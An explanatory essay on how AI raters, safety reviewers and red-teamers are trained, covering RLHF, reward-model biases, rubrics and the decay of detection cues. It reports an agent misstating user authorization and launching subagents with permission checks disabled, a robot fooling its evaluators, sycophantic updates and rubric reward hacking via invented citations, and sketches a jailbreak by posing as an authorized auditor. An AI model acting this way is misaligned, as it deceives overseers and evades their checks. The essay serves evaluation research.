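# What human raters and red-teamers should be taught that stays useful as AI models improve

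## Who judges AI systems, and what would make their training last?

Companies that build AI systems pay people to judge them. Some compare a model's answers, some attack the model to find its faults, and others read records of what it has done. Developers use these judgments to decide whether a model is fit for release. They also use many of the judgments in training, so the judges' preferences partly shape the next version. The judges need teaching, but much of what they learn is about the faults of current models, which change every few months.

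### Three jobs

The AI system being judged is usually a large language model, a program that learns to continue text by training on enormous amounts of it. Further training turns the model into an assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude. Anthropic engages workers for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing", according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which reports how the two models behaved in testing. Job titles differ between firms, but the work is roughly divided among raters, safety reviewers and red-teamers.

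Raters are paid to compare, score or correct AI outputs. Many papers call them annotators or labelers. Suppose a user asks whether ibuprofen is safe with a blood-pressure drug, and a rater sees two answers side by side. One is short and refers the user to a pharmacist. The other explains how the two drugs interact and cites a 2024 paper. The rater marks which is better, perhaps on a five-point scale, and goes on to the next pair.

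A red-teamer tries to make an AI system fail or cause harm so that the developer can fix the fault. For example, they might ask a chatbot how to break into a stranger's email account. If it refuses, they might pose as a security auditor with written permission, then spread the request over several innocent-looking turns, noting what works. Old tricks do not always become less effective on newer models. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorization it cannot verify somewhat more readily than the earlier Claude Opus 5.

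A safety reviewer reads records of an AI system's conversations, actions or reasoning to find dangerous or dishonest behaviour. Often the system is an agent, a model that carries out a long task by itself using tools such as a command line. For example, a programmer might tell an agent to repair some failing software. Two hundred steps in, a permission check blocks a command. The agent writes that the user has approved it, starts a second agent with the checks switched off, and finishes the repair. To find out whether the user did approve it, the reviewer has to scroll back and compare the user's words with the agent's account of them. Anthropic found both kinds of behaviour when it monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1. The model overstated what users had authorized and, very rarely, launched subagents with permission checks disabled. Such cases made up fewer than one in 10,000 of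 the monitored outputs, so someone reading logs at random would see almost only clean ones.

### How a rater's mistake becomes a model's habit

Raters have the most direct influence on what a model becomes, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In reinforcement learning, a system tries something, receives a score, and shifts towards whatever scored well. Nobody can write a formula to score most of what people want from an assistant, so RLHF infers the score from people's choices.

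OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a joint project with DeepMind, describes an early example of training an AI system on human judgments. A simulated figure at first moved at random, and a person repeatedly compared two short clips of it and picked the one closer to a backflip. The program fitted a scoring rule to the choices so far, trained the figure to score well under that rule, and then showed the person new pairs for which its predictions were least certain. The figure learned to do a backflip after about 900 choices, which took the person less than an hour.

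In the same project, a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place itself between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping. The evaluators had rewarded it based on what they could see. OpenAI fixed the problem by drawing thick white lines in the scene to help the evaluators judge depth.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to GPT-3 to produce InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They used a screening test to choose about 40 contractors. The contractors first wrote good answers to sample requests, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. Next they ranked four to nine of the model's answers to the same request, and the researchers used the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a person would prefer. Finally, the language model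 wrote new answers, the reward model scored them, and training made high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty kept the language model from drifting too far from its starting point.

The reward model gives each answer a single number, r. The gap between two numbers stands for the odds that a labeler would prefer one answer to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If the gap is zero, the reward model predicts that 50 people in 100 will choose A, and if A is one point ahead, it predicts about 73. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. This process does not use the rater's reason for choosing.

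In the ibuprofen example, the 2024 paper might not exist. One rater who picks that answer because the reference looks scholarly does little damage. If many raters do so, the reward model learns to give higher scores to text that looks like a reference, and it does the same on requests no rater has seen. The final stage of InstructGPT's training used about 31,000 prompts without any human labels, so the reward model alone scored the responses, using its estimate of what people prefer.

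Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists some well-known preferences of this kind, including a taste for long answers, for agreement and flattery, and for a good opening, and warns that they pass easily into the finished model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a public example from April 2025, when an update to ChatGPT's model GPT-4o added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI says the reward probably helped to make the model flatter people and endorse their doubts and impulses. Before the launch, some of the company's expert testers had reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the formal tests looked good, so OpenAI released the update. It began withdrawing it three days later.

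A trivial bias in a reward can also spread beyond its intended setting and affect several generations of models. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' increasingly frequent mentions of goblins to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets audited, that reward scored answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above answers to the same problem without them. The habit then spread to answers outside the Nerdy setting, and developers had begun training GPT-5.5 before they found the cause. OpenAI does not blame a human rater for the bias.

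### From quick preferences to written criteria

The rater's job has moved some way from picking the better of two answers. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), a 2026 feature on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes Katya (a pseudonym), a former journalist and marketing writer who found work through Mercor, a company that sells training data. She joined several hundred people who were inventing questions for a chatbot, writing an ideal answer to each, and listing in detail what made the answer ideal. One task took hours. According to Fortune (2026), Mercor took on 30,000 contractors in a year, and they use detailed scoring criteria to grade work such as financial memos and legal briefs.

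The change came because ratings had produced chatbots that sounded clever but were unreliable. Programming was an exception, because a computer can test code by running it. Nobody can test a financial analysis that way, so AI companies have paid professionals billions of dollars to write down what good work consists of, 凤凰网 reports.

Such a list of criteria is called a rubric, and it can replace the reward model's overall score. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) proposed using checklists as the reward in fields where answers can't be checked automatically. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how the score is usually calculated. Each criterion has a weight, positive if it describes something desirable and negative if it describes something undesirable, and an AI system decides whether each one holds for the answer. The score is the weight of the good things the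 answer does plus the weight of the bad things it avoids, divided by the total weight.

Suppose the ibuprofen rubric gives five points for explaining the interaction, three for citing a source, and minus two for telling the user to stop a prescribed drug. If the AI judge checks only that a source is there, an answer can gain three points by citing a made-up paper. The expert wrote "cites a source" but meant "cites a real source that supports the claim", and the judge repeats that mistake every time it applies the rubric. Rubrics do catch some errors that cruder scoring misses. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes some that penalize spurious reasoning in mathematics that a simple right-or-wrong check would have let through.

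Machines now do much of the scoring, but people are still needed, partly to decide what a good answer is and to notice when the AI judge gets it wrong. There is also some evidence that people and AI raters notice different things. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people and an AI rater checked 1,918 sentences from the answers of Google's Gemini. The AI rater was right more often overall, but on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, it scored 60.5% and people scored 71.3%. This is the basic case for using both. Lambert notes that there is no public information on how developers of the latest models divide the work between people and AI.

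### Agreement and accuracy

Employers often have no answer key for their raters' work, so they measure agreement (how often raters give the same label) instead of accuracy (how often a label matches the true answer). Ouyang and colleagues reported that their contractors agreed 72.6% of the time, while a second group, which had not taken the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. The higher figure doesn't show that the unscreened group judged better, because raters can agree perfectly on a wrong answer when they all fall for the same scholarly-looking reference.

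The fact-checking experiment allows a rough estimate of how much error raters share. A single rater was right 75.1% of the time. With about five ratings per sentence, a majority vote should be right about 90% of the time if raters' mistakes were independent. Jain and colleagues got 80.6%. Part of the gap may come from how they counted ties and from differences between raters, but the most likely explanation is that raters tended to get the same sentences wrong. Adding raters does little to correct an error they share, but teaching them might. The "true" answers in this experiment came from other, more careful human raters, and many questions of tone or helpfulness have no answer key.

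### What an invented citation can teach

People who judge AI systems rarely keep working with a model they know. Lambert explains that developers want preferences about the outputs of the model they are currently training, or a close relative, because each model writes in its own patterns. Raters therefore have to apply what they learned on the last project to a new model almost immediately, and whether it still helps depends on what kind of thing they learned.

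Invented citations are a useful example because they are common and usually easy tover­ify. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models for scholarly references and looked for each one in three databases. Depending on the model, between 11.4% and 56.8% of the references did not match a real work. Web search reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, found that 3% to 13% of the web addresses cited by ten search-equipped systems had probably never existed. Sometimes the paper is real but the citation gets its details wrong, which *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) distinguishes from fabrication. A citation can also be accurate in every detail and point to a paper that does not support the claim.

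A cue is an observable feature, such as the year of a reference, that a judge takes as a sign of something else. In *GhostCite* (2026), the share of references that the tested models invented rose from 27.61% among those dated 2000 to 98.75% among those dated 2025. A rater working with those models would have good reason to distrust recent references. But the pattern probably exists because the models had read few recent papers in training, and a model that can search the web can find those papers.

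That makes the date a model-specific cue, meaning it is informative only because of how a particular generation of models behaves. Dead links are an even clearer example. In the study by Rao and colleagues, none of the dead links from four OpenAI models had any trace in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. A rater who assumed that every dead link was invented would have been right every time, though there were only about 110 of them. But 65% of the dead links from OpenAI's deep research agent had once led to real pages, so the same rater would have wrongly accused that agent of inventing about two-thirds of its dead links.

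A lasting skill is a way of checking or reasoning that still improves judgments when the model changes. For a cited paper, it means searching for the title, opening the paper and reading it to see whether it says what the answer claims. This works on text by any model or human author, but it is slow. Raters in the fact-checking experiment got through about 25 sentences an hour.

Transfer means using something learned on one set of cases to do better on a different set, and it can be partial. Naser trained a small program to spot invented references from their wording alone. Given one invented and one real reference, it ranked them correctly 87.6% of the time, and 83.4% when they came from a model it had not trained on. So surface cues can carry over, at least between models available at the same time. It is less certain that they will carry over to a model's successor, since even the rate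 of invented references changes unpredictably between generations. In the same tests, that rate fell from 45.3% to 11.4% between generations of OpenAI's small model, but rose from 48.8% to 56.8% for Anthropic's.

A good rater of the ibuprofen answer may draw on several kinds of knowledge. She may know the model's current faults, such as making up recent papers. She may know pharmacology. She may know what counts as harm, and so treat a wrong dose as more serious than a wrong page number. She may also know how to check a claim and which errors she is prone to, such as favoring long, confident answers with references at the end.

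The first of these may not be the only one that goes out of date. Knowledge of pharmacology helps less once the model can answer pharmacology questions better than the rater. Ideas of harm need extending when models gain new abilities. The contractors of 2022 flagged violent, sexual or denigrating text, and those categories would not help a rater decide whether an agent may switch off a permission check. Raters can check a claim only if they have time and something to check it against. Raters' knowledge of their own weaknesses might become more valuable, since training pushes models towards whatever fools them. Experiments are needed to find out which of these kinds of knowledge still help on the next model, and by how much.

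## How are raters taught today?

Most rating projects train new raters in roughly the same order. Candidates take a screening test and read the guidelines, which are written instructions on what to look for and how to decide. They practise on items whose answers the staff have already settled, get feedback on their mistakes, and move on to live work. Someone audits a sample of that work, and managers revise the guidelines when raters keep getting something wrong or the client wants something different. Published papers and leaked documents describe the guidelines and audits fairly well. Much of the evidence about practice and feedback comes from workers, many of whom report getting little of either.

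### Two starting points in 2022

OpenAI and Anthropic began with opposite ideas about how much to tell raters. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues wanted contractors who already judged as the researchers did. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked model answers, and the researchers compared these choices with their own. Candidates also wrote replies to some delicate requests, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7, and listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise offensive speech. The pass mark was roughly 75% agreement with the researchers and a 6 for the written replies. Those hired were introduced to the project, received detailed instructions for each task, and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room. Raters who had not been screened also agreed well with one another, so the test may have added little to consistency.

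The instructions also changed during the project. The researchers told contractors to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when producing training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. If a user asked for a persuasive leaflet claiming that a common vaccine causes infertility, a rater following the training rule could prefer a fluent leaflet to a refusal, while a rater following the evaluation rule should prefer the refusal. The researchers cared most about the evaluation priorities, but training a model on them would have required difficult decisions about when it should refuse, which they left for later. So a rule that a rater has learned can stop applying because the employer wants something else, even if the model's faults stay the same.

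Anthropic mostly let workers decide what made an answer better. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), people chatted with a model and chose the better of two answers at each turn. The researchers were testing a training method and did not want to prescribe what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, so they let the workers interpret both words. They also did not select workers for agreeing with them. When they checked afterwards, workers and researchers had agreed only about 63% of the time, compared with about 50% expected from guessing.

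Later developers have mostly followed OpenAI's approach and put more in writing. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a large public set of human ratings made for the chip company NVIDIA. It classes Anthropic's data among the low-quality early collections and attributes the low quality to weak models and limited checks on the workers. The paper was presenting a rival dataset, but the 63% figure supports its claim about limited checks, at least if the researchers' own judgments were sound.

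### Getting onto a project

NVIDIA used more than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions to judge over 40,000 pairs of answers. Scale AI, a company that sells training data, supplied the raters for general, scientific and programming questions, and the translation company Translated supplied those for languages other than English. Science raters needed a relevant degree, programming raters needed experience as software engineers, and multilingual raters had to be fluent in the language they judged. For an earlier 2023 dataset in the same series, candidates took a training course and did trial assignments, and only those who passed could join.

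A chemistry degree is good evidence that a rater knows chemistry, but poor evidence that she will open the papers an answer cites. A trial assignment can test whether she does, if it includes an answer with a bad citation and the person marking it knows the citation is bad.

Candidates often go through this stage unpaid. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (Alphabet Workers Union, 2025) reports a survey of 160 data workers in the United States and interviews with 15 of them, carried out between April and July 2025. The union (AWU-CWA), which organises staff and contractors of Google's parent company, released it with TechEquity, a campaign group. They piloted the questions on union members, then posted the survey on social media and shared it through workers' networks. People with a grievance were probably more likely to answer, so the percentages can't represent the whole workforce. Still,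 the respondents worked for 28 vendors, and some of their accounts are specific enough to be useful.

Of those respondents, 53% said they went unpaid for qualification tests, and 26% said they went unpaid for training time. Among independent contractors, 56% reported unpaid training time, compared with 10% of full-time employees. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, based on more than 50 interviews on four continents, likewise reports that workers at Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI, mostly went unpaid for training and meetings. One rater in Ohio told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that employers "suggest" training instead of requiring it so that they don't have to pay for it. Unpaid training gives raters a reason to skim the guidelines and start earning.

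### What the guidelines ask for

Under the guidelines that Wang and colleagues published, a rater reads a user's request and two answers from different models, then decides whether to rate them. She skips the task if, for example, it contains a real person's private details, requires knowledge of events after July 2024, or depends on something the models could not do, such as opening a web page. She also skips requests for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice. Raters on this project would therefore never rate the question about ibuprofen and blood-pressure drugs, and they get no practice on some of the answers where a mistake could do the most harm.

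If the task is valid, she scores each answer from 1 to 5 on five scales:

- correctness and completeness
- coherence and clarity
- simple or complex language
- brevity or wordiness
- overall helpfulness

Most of the guidance explains what each number means. A 4 for correctness, for example, allows a little missing information but no invented facts, while a 3 allows minor inventions. The rater also ticks boxes for faults such as an unwarranted refusal or a contradiction. Then she chooses the better answer and marks it as slightly better, better or much better. There is no option for a tie, so if she can't separate the two, she should mark the shorter one as slightly better, which works against the well-known preference for long answers.

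The guidelines include an example of how to weigh errors. The user asks who won the 2024 European football championship. One answer correctly names Spain but gets the date and city of the final wrong. The other gets the date and city right but names England. The rater should prefer the first answer, even though it has more mistakes, because the user asked who won.

Raters may check facts using a search engine and free public pages, but may not use a language model. They explain each helpfulness score in 50 to 250 words, opening with a set sentence such as "The response is mostly helpful." They must leave out the links they used for fact-checking. This keeps the explanations tidy and uniform, but later readers can't easily tell which sources the rater consulted, if any.

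OpenAI uses hundreds of contractors to work with real ChatGPT conversations on a project called Lily. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), an investigation for the technology news site 404 Media, drew on leaked instruction guides, internal chat channels and users' prompts. A contractor picks a task from a dashboard and reads what a user wrote, sometimes with a summary of the user's earlier requests. She then summarises what she thinks the user wants before rating and criticising a set of ChatGPT answers. The guides don't seem to give a reason for summarising the request first, but it probably helps by making the rater settle on a reading of the request before she compares the answers, and by letting an auditor see whether a strange rating came from misreading the user.

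One guide defines an excellent response as one that understands the user's intent, gives "helpful and accurate assistance" and has a clear, natural and suitably warm style. The documents Cox saw show contractors training ChatGPT to flatter less and stop presenting itself as human. Tech Times' *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026), a second-hand account of the same investigation, reports for example that ChatGPT may tell a user "I found some information", but may not begin a sentence with "as a chef, I like to" or claim to know what an experience is like.

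Tech Times adds that Lily's raters do not grade accuracy beyond flagging obvious mistakes, and infers that other teams check it. If so, a Lily rater could mark an answer down for claiming to be a chef but let through a cookbook it made up. Dividing the work this way makes each job easier to teach, but a rater can spend months on such a project and become very good at judging tone without learning to check a source. The guide also tells contractors to escalate tasks that raise safety concerns or contain personal information.

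### Practice and feedback

Definitions alone rarely settle hard cases, so a good course needs examples and corrections. Video captioning is a useful illustration because the errors are easy to see. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (Cen, Li et al., 2026) found that untrained annotators often confused a camera moving forward with a lens zooming in. They also called a shot of a whole person a close-up, and called any high view a bird's-eye view, which in film means looking straight down. Other mistakes came from looking too quickly. For example, an annotator sees a hand on the right of the frame and writes "right hand", though the person is facing the camera and it is her left.

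Cen and colleagues spent a year with more than 100 film-makers, game designers and other professionals writing a shared vocabulary. It has over 200 basic terms, each with a definition, video examples, awkward cases and rules for deciding between similar labels. The researchers then screened annotators, trained them to use it and gave them incentives to get details right. Even trained annotators could not reliably write a full caption of 200 to 400 words from scratch, so a model writes the first draft from the annotator's labels. The annotator lists what is wrong or missing and how to fix it, the model revises the caption, and the annotator corrects her criticism until the caption is right.

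This gives the annotator immediate practice in finding errors, and each round shows her whether her criticism was clear enough for the model to act on. But to learn what she overlooked, she needs a second person or an item with a known answer. Preparing people this carefully takes a lot of work, and spending a year on definitions is worthwhile only if they last. These may last because they describe cameras and bodies, and "bird's-eye view" means the same thing whichever model wrote the caption.

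Workers on other projects describe much less training. In the union survey, 15% of respondents called their training highly effective, 49% moderately effective and 36% not effective. The report's headline figure is that 87% regularly get tasks they lack adequate training for, but "regularly" includes once a month, and the answers listed add up to 83%. Counting only those who said it happened several times a week or more gives 46%. A Telus worker said his training covered only ordinary tasks, although his employer tested him every week with quality-control items. A rater in Texas, working on Google projects through the contractor GlobalLogic, said she got almost no training and had to be 97% accurate, judged against documents that did not cover the range of answers she had to rate.

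The usefulness of a target like 97% depends on the accuracy of the answer key. A former Outlier worker, an expert in business, described losing marks to a reviewer who had no such expertise, and then having to appeal. Managers suggested that it was easier to raise the average by doing more tasks than to appeal. If that is what happened, the worker learned to produce what the reviewer expected, and the reviewer's errors would have spread to the people under review.

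Raters often get no explanation when their work is rejected. Only 14% of the survey's respondents found the standards for staying in good standing completely clear, and some said they never learned why a task had been rejected. "How can you improve if you don't know that?" one asked. An unexplained rejection can still help an employer decide whom to keep, but it teaches the rater almost nothing, because she can't tell whether she missed an error, misread the rule or had a careless reviewer.

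### Live work and audits

Projects control the quality of live work partly by collecting several opinions. Wang and colleagues asked three to five people to rate each pair, kept the three ratings that agreed most, and averaged them. If those three still differed by more than two points, they discarded the pair, reasoning that the question was too subjective or that someone had missed something important.

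This removes careless ratings, but it can remove careful ones too. Suppose the second answer in a pair supports its claims with a book that does not exist. Four raters are impressed by the book and rate the pair +2, in favor of the second answer. The fifth searches for the book, finds nothing, and strongly prefers the first answer, so she rates the pair −3. The project keeps the three closest ratings, which are all +2, so it drops her −3 and records the second answer as better. With only three raters, two at +2 and one at −3, the project discards the pair. It doesn't use her finding in either case, and if it also judges raters by how often they match the majority, her search counts against her.

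The filtering also inflates the published agreement. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. They credit this partly to strict recruitment and partly to removing outlying ratings and pairs with large disagreements. The figure is therefore weak evidence that the raters learned to judge well.

Time limits also make careful checking harder. Of the survey's respondents, 69% had to meet an average estimated time for each task, and more than half of those said it was often too short to do the task accurately. One contractor on Google projects checked facts all day with five minutes per task, which is enough for about two sentences at the pace of the raters who checked Gemini's answers. A former Outlier worker had the same five minutes to read and grade something the length of an essay. On some projects, a task that ran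 past its limit expired, and the worker lost the pay for it. Under those conditions, a rater who has been taught to open every source will soon stop, and more training would not change that.

The auditors also look for raters who let an AI system do the work. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports on OpenAI projects that can involve more than ten thousand contractors, some of whom review the others' work. Under their guide, these reviewers may not use AI detectors, which it describes as unreliable, and must judge the overall pattern rather than a single clue. They also may not explain their suspicions to the contractor, because people who know the signs can hide them. This secrecy is reasonable for catching cheats, but it prevents an honest contractor who happens to write like a chatbot from learning what led to the accusation.

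Contractors told Cox that people lost their jobs for using AI. Mercor, which employed two of them, replied that it hires experts for their judgment, that its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects, and that it removes anyone it confirms has done so. Another contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, admitted to choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst. Better teaching would not have prevented this, because the contractor already knew which answer was worse.

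### Guidelines that keep changing

When auditors find a confusing rule, managers are supposed to fix it. Ouyang and colleagues revised their instructions partly for this reason. But a Lily reviewer said that the rules constantly shifted and often conflicted, according to Tech Times. A fact-checker in Florida told AWU-CWA and TechEquity of three or four revisions in quick succession, and guessed that poor instructions cause 75% of unusable work. That number is one person's impression, but the mechanism is plausible. If half the raters are still following last week's rule, poor communication will make them disagree with the others, and the disagreement will look like bad judgment.

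Some revisions change what a rater needs to know. Google used to encourage raters to pass on specialised answers if they lacked the expertise to approve them. AWU-CWA and TechEquity report that in late 2024 Google began encouraging raters to rate the parts they understood. Under the earlier policy, a rater could have sent the ibuprofen answer to a pharmacist. Under the newer one, she might rate its clarity and tone but not the drug interaction, which works only if someone who uses her rating knows she left the interaction unchecked.

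Managers also move people between tasks. One GlobalLogic worker had become skilled at judging a model's accuracy, tone and relevance when her tasks changed without warning. She now does something different each day and rarely uses what she learned over the previous year. Her skills became less useful because of how her employer assigned work, not because of a new model.

### What outsiders can and can't see

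Much of this training is confidential. Non-disclosure agreements prevent many workers from describing their jobs even to a future employer, and the contractors who spoke to 404 Media did so anonymously and without permission. Academic datasets are often no more open. Cen and colleagues looked at eight widely used video datasets and found only one whose makers had given annotators a detailed policy, which the makers have not released.

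Even published guidelines may not show everything raters were taught, because the vendor may add its own training. In NVIDIA's data, Scale AI's raters mostly judged one answer plainly "better", while Translated's more often chose "slightly better". Wang and colleagues, who commissioned the ratings, could only guess at what the raters had been taught. They suggest that Scale AI may train its people, deliberately or not, to give stronger verdicts, but add that easier questions in the multilingual set could also explain the gap.

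Official descriptions of a firm can also differ from its workers' accounts. The NVIDIA paper lists Scale AI's round-the-clock support teams, moderated discussion channels and anonymous hotline. A former worker on Scale AI's Outlier platform described being suspended without pay for three months and getting a reply from support that read like a template. Both accounts could be true, since a company can have a support team that fails some of the workers who contact it.

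The leaked OpenAI guides need similar care because they come from a few projects at one company, journalists chose the passages to quote, and the rules may have changed since. Pay varies widely between projects, and training may well vary too. A Lily reviewer reportedly earned more than $50 an hour, against a median of $15 in the union survey. Other companies also have people read real chats. Anthropic confirmed that it does so for users who switch the setting on, and Google tells Gemini users that people review some saved conversations, as The Next Web's *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (2026) notes. But these disclosures don't show what the reviewers are taught. Other large projects probably also use written criteria, escalation rules and people who check the raters, since both OpenAI and NVIDIA do. But a particular rule, such as the ban on "as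 a chef", is evidence only about Project Lily around September 2026.

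## Which instructions depend on the habits of current models?

A Lily rater who marks down "as a chef, I like to" is applying a rule that would suit any chatbot, that it shouldn't claim experiences it never had. She is also relying on ChatGPT's current habit of using roughly those words. If the next version writes "after years at the stove" instead, the rule still applies, but the phrase she memorised won't help her. Many instructions combine a standard with a cue like this, and the cue is usually the part that goes out of date.

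### How much a cue is worth

A cue is useful if it turns up more often in bad answers than in good ones. The likelihood ratio measures how much more often:

likelihood ratio = P(cue given a bad answer) / P(cue given a good answer)

A rater starts with the odds that any answer from this model is bad, and multiplies them by the ratio when she sees the cue:

new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

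Suppose 20% of a model's answers are bad, and the cue is a reference from the past year. The cue appears in 40% of bad answers and 10% of good ones, so the ratio is 4. The prior odds that an answer is bad are one to four, and multiplying by 4 makes them even, so an answer with the cue is 50% likely to be bad. In 1,000 answers, the cue would appear in 80 of the 200 bad ones and 80 of the 800 good ones.

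A second model can search the web. It still gives bad answers 20% of the time, but only 12% of those bad answers contain recent references. For a third model, 5% of bad answers contain them. Good answers contain recent references 10% of the time for all three models.

| Model | Likelihood ratio | Chance that an answer with the cue is bad | Correct choices if the rater avoids the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
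| First | 4 | 50% | 86% |
| Second | 1.2 | 23% | 55% |
| Third | 0.5 | 11% | 32% |

The last column is for a rater who compares a good answer with a bad one, only one of which contains the cue, and picks the one without it. The calculation assumes that the cue appears in each answer independently. With the third model, she would do worse than chance, because a recent reference is now slightly more common in good answers than in bad ones.

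A rater who still believes that 50% of answers with the cue are bad also does worse than one who ignores the cue and gives every answer a 20% chance of being bad. This is already true with the second model, even though answers with the cue are still more likely to be bad than those without it. The correct figure is 23%, so the 50% estimate is off by 27 points and the 20% estimate by only 3. The first rater also trusts answers without the cue too much, because about 14% of them were bad with the first model and 21% are with the third.

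The prior odds matter as much as the ratio. The software developer Simon Willison quotes figures from Anthropic on conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of them overall, but in 38% of those about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. If a rater saw a cue for sycophancy with a ratio of 4, the chance of sycophancy would be 28% in an average conversation and 71% in one about spirituality.

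### Why cues stop working

Some cues become outdated because models improve. Early chatbots often broke off mid-answer or mentioned their "last knowledge update", and people pasted the results into Wikipedia. *Signs of AI writing*, a guide by the volunteer editors of WikiProject AI Cleanup, now lists both as historical indicators. Improvement can also weaken a cue by making bad answers rarer. A cue that is four times as common in bad answers as in good ones raises the chance that an answer is bad to 50% if 20% of all answers are bad, but to only 17% if 5% are.

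Training on ratings can also remove the visible sign of a fault without removing the fault. Suppose raters notice that "studies show", with no study named, often introduces a false claim, and start marking the phrase down. The reward model learns to score the phrase low, so the language model can score better by dropping it and keeping the false claim. Mercor's *Writing great instructions*, a guide for companies that employ annotators, acknowledges that models pick up the stylistic preferences people show when ranking answers. A rater who watches only for the phrase can't tell whether the model has stopped making the false claims or just stopped introducing them that way. To find out, someone has to check a random sample of answers thoroughly, including those without the phrase, and see whether the share of bad answers has fallen.

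The em dash is a public example of a sign that companies worked to remove, though removing it doesn't make a model's claims more accurate. In October 2025 the Wikipedia guide still treated heavy use of em dashes as a sign of AI writing, while assuring editors that "No one is taking your em-dashes away" (quoted in FlowingData's *Signs of AI writing on Wikipedia*, 2025). A year later the guide listed the sign as historical. WikiProject AI Cleanup explains that the habit had become notorious and some companies tried to suppress it, most notably OpenAI with GPT-5.1. The guide also cites a July 2026 study in which ChatGPT used fewer em dashes than professional writers did. When the alternative is a professional writer, an em dash is therefore now slight evidence that ChatGPT did *not* write the text, as with the third model in the table.

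It's unclear how much of this came from ratings and how much from direct instructions to the model. The same uncertainty applies to the words "delve" and "intricate". *Beyond Via* (2026) reports that they were once typical of ChatGPT and that newer models no longer use them.

The third cause is that people who know a cue hide it. In *Human-LLM Coevolution* (2025), Geng and Trotta counted words in research paper abstracts. "Delve" became rarer soon after people pointed it out in early 2024, while "significant", a more common word that ChatGPT also favours, kept rising. They suggest that some authors had begun choosing or editing the model's output to avoid the notorious words. But *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026), which found a peak in 2024 and a sharp fall in 2025, describes the pattern as consistent with both newer models and greater public awareness, which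 word counts alone can't separate.

Hiding a sign may even increase the behaviour that the sign was supposed to reveal. Jagadeesan, Hashimoto and Kleinberg (2026), in *LLM Detection as an Intervention*, built a mathematical model of a writer who decides how much work to give a language model and how much to edit the result. A detector flags the text if one feature, such as the frequency of "delve", exceeds a threshold. The writer chooses whatever gives the highest value of:

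quality − penalty if flagged − cost of writing it herself − cost of editing

They prove that the feature rises or stays level when writers get access to the language model, and falls or stays level when the detector is introduced. But some writers respond to the detector by using the language model more. For example, a contractor might write half of a text herself because the model's clichés would spoil that half. Once a detector forces her to edit out clichés anyway, letting the model write more of the text may add little work. Other writers use the model less and lose the parts it did better than they could, so quality falls. The proofs show that these responses can happen under the proofs' assumptions, but not how often they do. Still, an employer who sees fewer em dashes in contractors' work can't conclude that fewer contractors are using AI.

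### Training evaluators to spot common AI failures

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) taught evaluators both lasting standards and the faults of current models. They collected 240 finished freelance projects, including animations, floor plans and data analyses, and gave AI agents the same briefs. The evaluators judged whether each agent's work was at least as good as the professional's and whether a client would accept it.

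The evaluators' training videos and documents emphasised judging work as a reasonable client would and forgiving an agent's small flaws or omissions if the professional's version had similar ones. They also emphasised some common AI failures, such as nonsensical text in images, designs that are inconsistent across files, and pixel images when the client had asked for vector graphics, which stay sharp at any size. Evaluators could stop and fail the work if they found a flaw that made it unusable.

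Mazeika and colleagues revised the instructions and audited the evaluators' work until agreement on a random subset of projects reached at least 85%. Agreement with the final version was 94.4%, but this is almost no evidence that the training worked, because even the best agent passed only 2.5% of the projects. Two evaluators who each passed 2.5% of projects at random, without opening a file, would agree about 95% of the time (0.975² + 0.025²).

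The researchers' audits are better evidence. The researchers rechecked every pass, and two of them re-evaluated work from 50 random projects and found no case where an evaluator had wrongly failed an agent. So the verdicts were probably sound, but Mazeika and colleagues also say the agents' mistakes were often "glaring". Some agents delivered empty files, or eight seconds of video instead of eight minutes. Evaluators found it harder to compare two agents' work. When they chose between the first, the second and a tie, they agreed 56.9% of the time, compared with 33% by chance.

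Newer agents make subtler mistakes. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, a later update on the same projects, reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 passed 15.8% of them. One project required GPT-5.5 to redesign a bathroom and supply photorealistic pictures of it. GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and malformed. The evaluators' list of failures includes mismatches between files, but an evaluator will notice this one only by opening the 3D file and looking at the geometry.

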